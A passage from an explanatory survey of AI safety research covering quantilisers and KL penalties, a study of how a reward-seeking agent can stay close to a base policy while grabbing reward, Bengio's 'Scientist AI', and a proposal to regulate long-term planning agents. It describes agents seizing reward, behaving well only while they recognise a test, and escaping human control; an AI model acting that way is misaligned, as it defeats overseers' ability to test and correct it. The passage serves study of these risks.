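A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of at most 6.6 bits from its base distribution, so both methods limit how far the agent can move from that distribution. Marklund and colleagues prove that some limit of this kind helps, however few bits of information the designer conveys. With some substitute reward and penalty strength, the agent does better than a policy chosen without that information, provided that the best policies chosen without it are not always equally good. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", doesn't identify the right strength, and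 too weak a penalty brings back the catastrophe.

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell found a deeper problem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). The base policy is only a prediction of what a person would do. In a situation unlike any in its data, a good Bayesian predictor is unsure what a person would do, so it must give some probability to many simple patterns of behaviour, including ones no person would choose. If a short program of 50 bits describes a way to grab reward, following it adds roughly 50 bits of divergence in total, whether it lasts for a hundred steps or a million, and that is small over a long run. The agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. They fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the effect matters in practice, although current systems were too weak to show it in full. Their remedy is a base policy that avoids anything a person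 *might not* do and asks for help when its models of the person disagree, much like the pessimistic agents with mentors described earlier.

The most thorough solution is to build a system that doesn't pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes one called "Scientist AI". One part of it generates theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving a probability with each answer. The system collects no reward from the world and has no preferred outcome. It could help with research, and it could also act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

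Scientist AI would use the world model that a capable agent needs and leave out the rest of the agent. But there may be little difference between such a predictor and an agent. Self-AIXI and AIQI replace most of an agent's planning with predictions, so anyone who repeatedly asked a very good predictor which action would earn the most money, and carried out the answers, would have built an agent. Scientist AI could therefore be safe in itself and still make dangerous agents easier to build. Developers also have a commercial reason to build agents directly, because customers want tasks done as well as questions answered.

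### Regulating long-term planners

If technical repairs are incomplete and companies have reasons to ignore them, governments could restrict the agents themselves. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, April 2024) proposes this for long-term planning agents, which it defines roughly as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan better serves a given goal over a long time. Unlike a myopic agent, an agent with a long horizon has time to benefit from securing its reward.

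They argue that safety tests can't settle whether a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is safe. If the agent recognises the test, it has a reason to behave well until the test ends. If the test gives it a real opportunity to escape human control, the test itself is dangerous. They therefore want governments to prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, instead of approving them one by one. Regulators would estimate the computing power and existing models needed to build a dangerous agent, and developers would have to report when they hold those resources and how they use them.

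Gallow's and Thorstad's objections to the theory of convergent sub-goals weaken the case for banning a whole class of agents. But the proposal is about agents that plan far ahead for a reward they could secure by taking control, and Tarsney's conclusion about agents close to absolute power supports concern about them. The proposal doesn't require random goals or a count of end states. The harder problem is deciding which agents the rule covers. A company that trains a language model on tasks lasting a few hours could truthfully say that it never designed a long-term planner. Training may still have given the model an aim that outlasts any single task, and no regulator has a dependable way to check.
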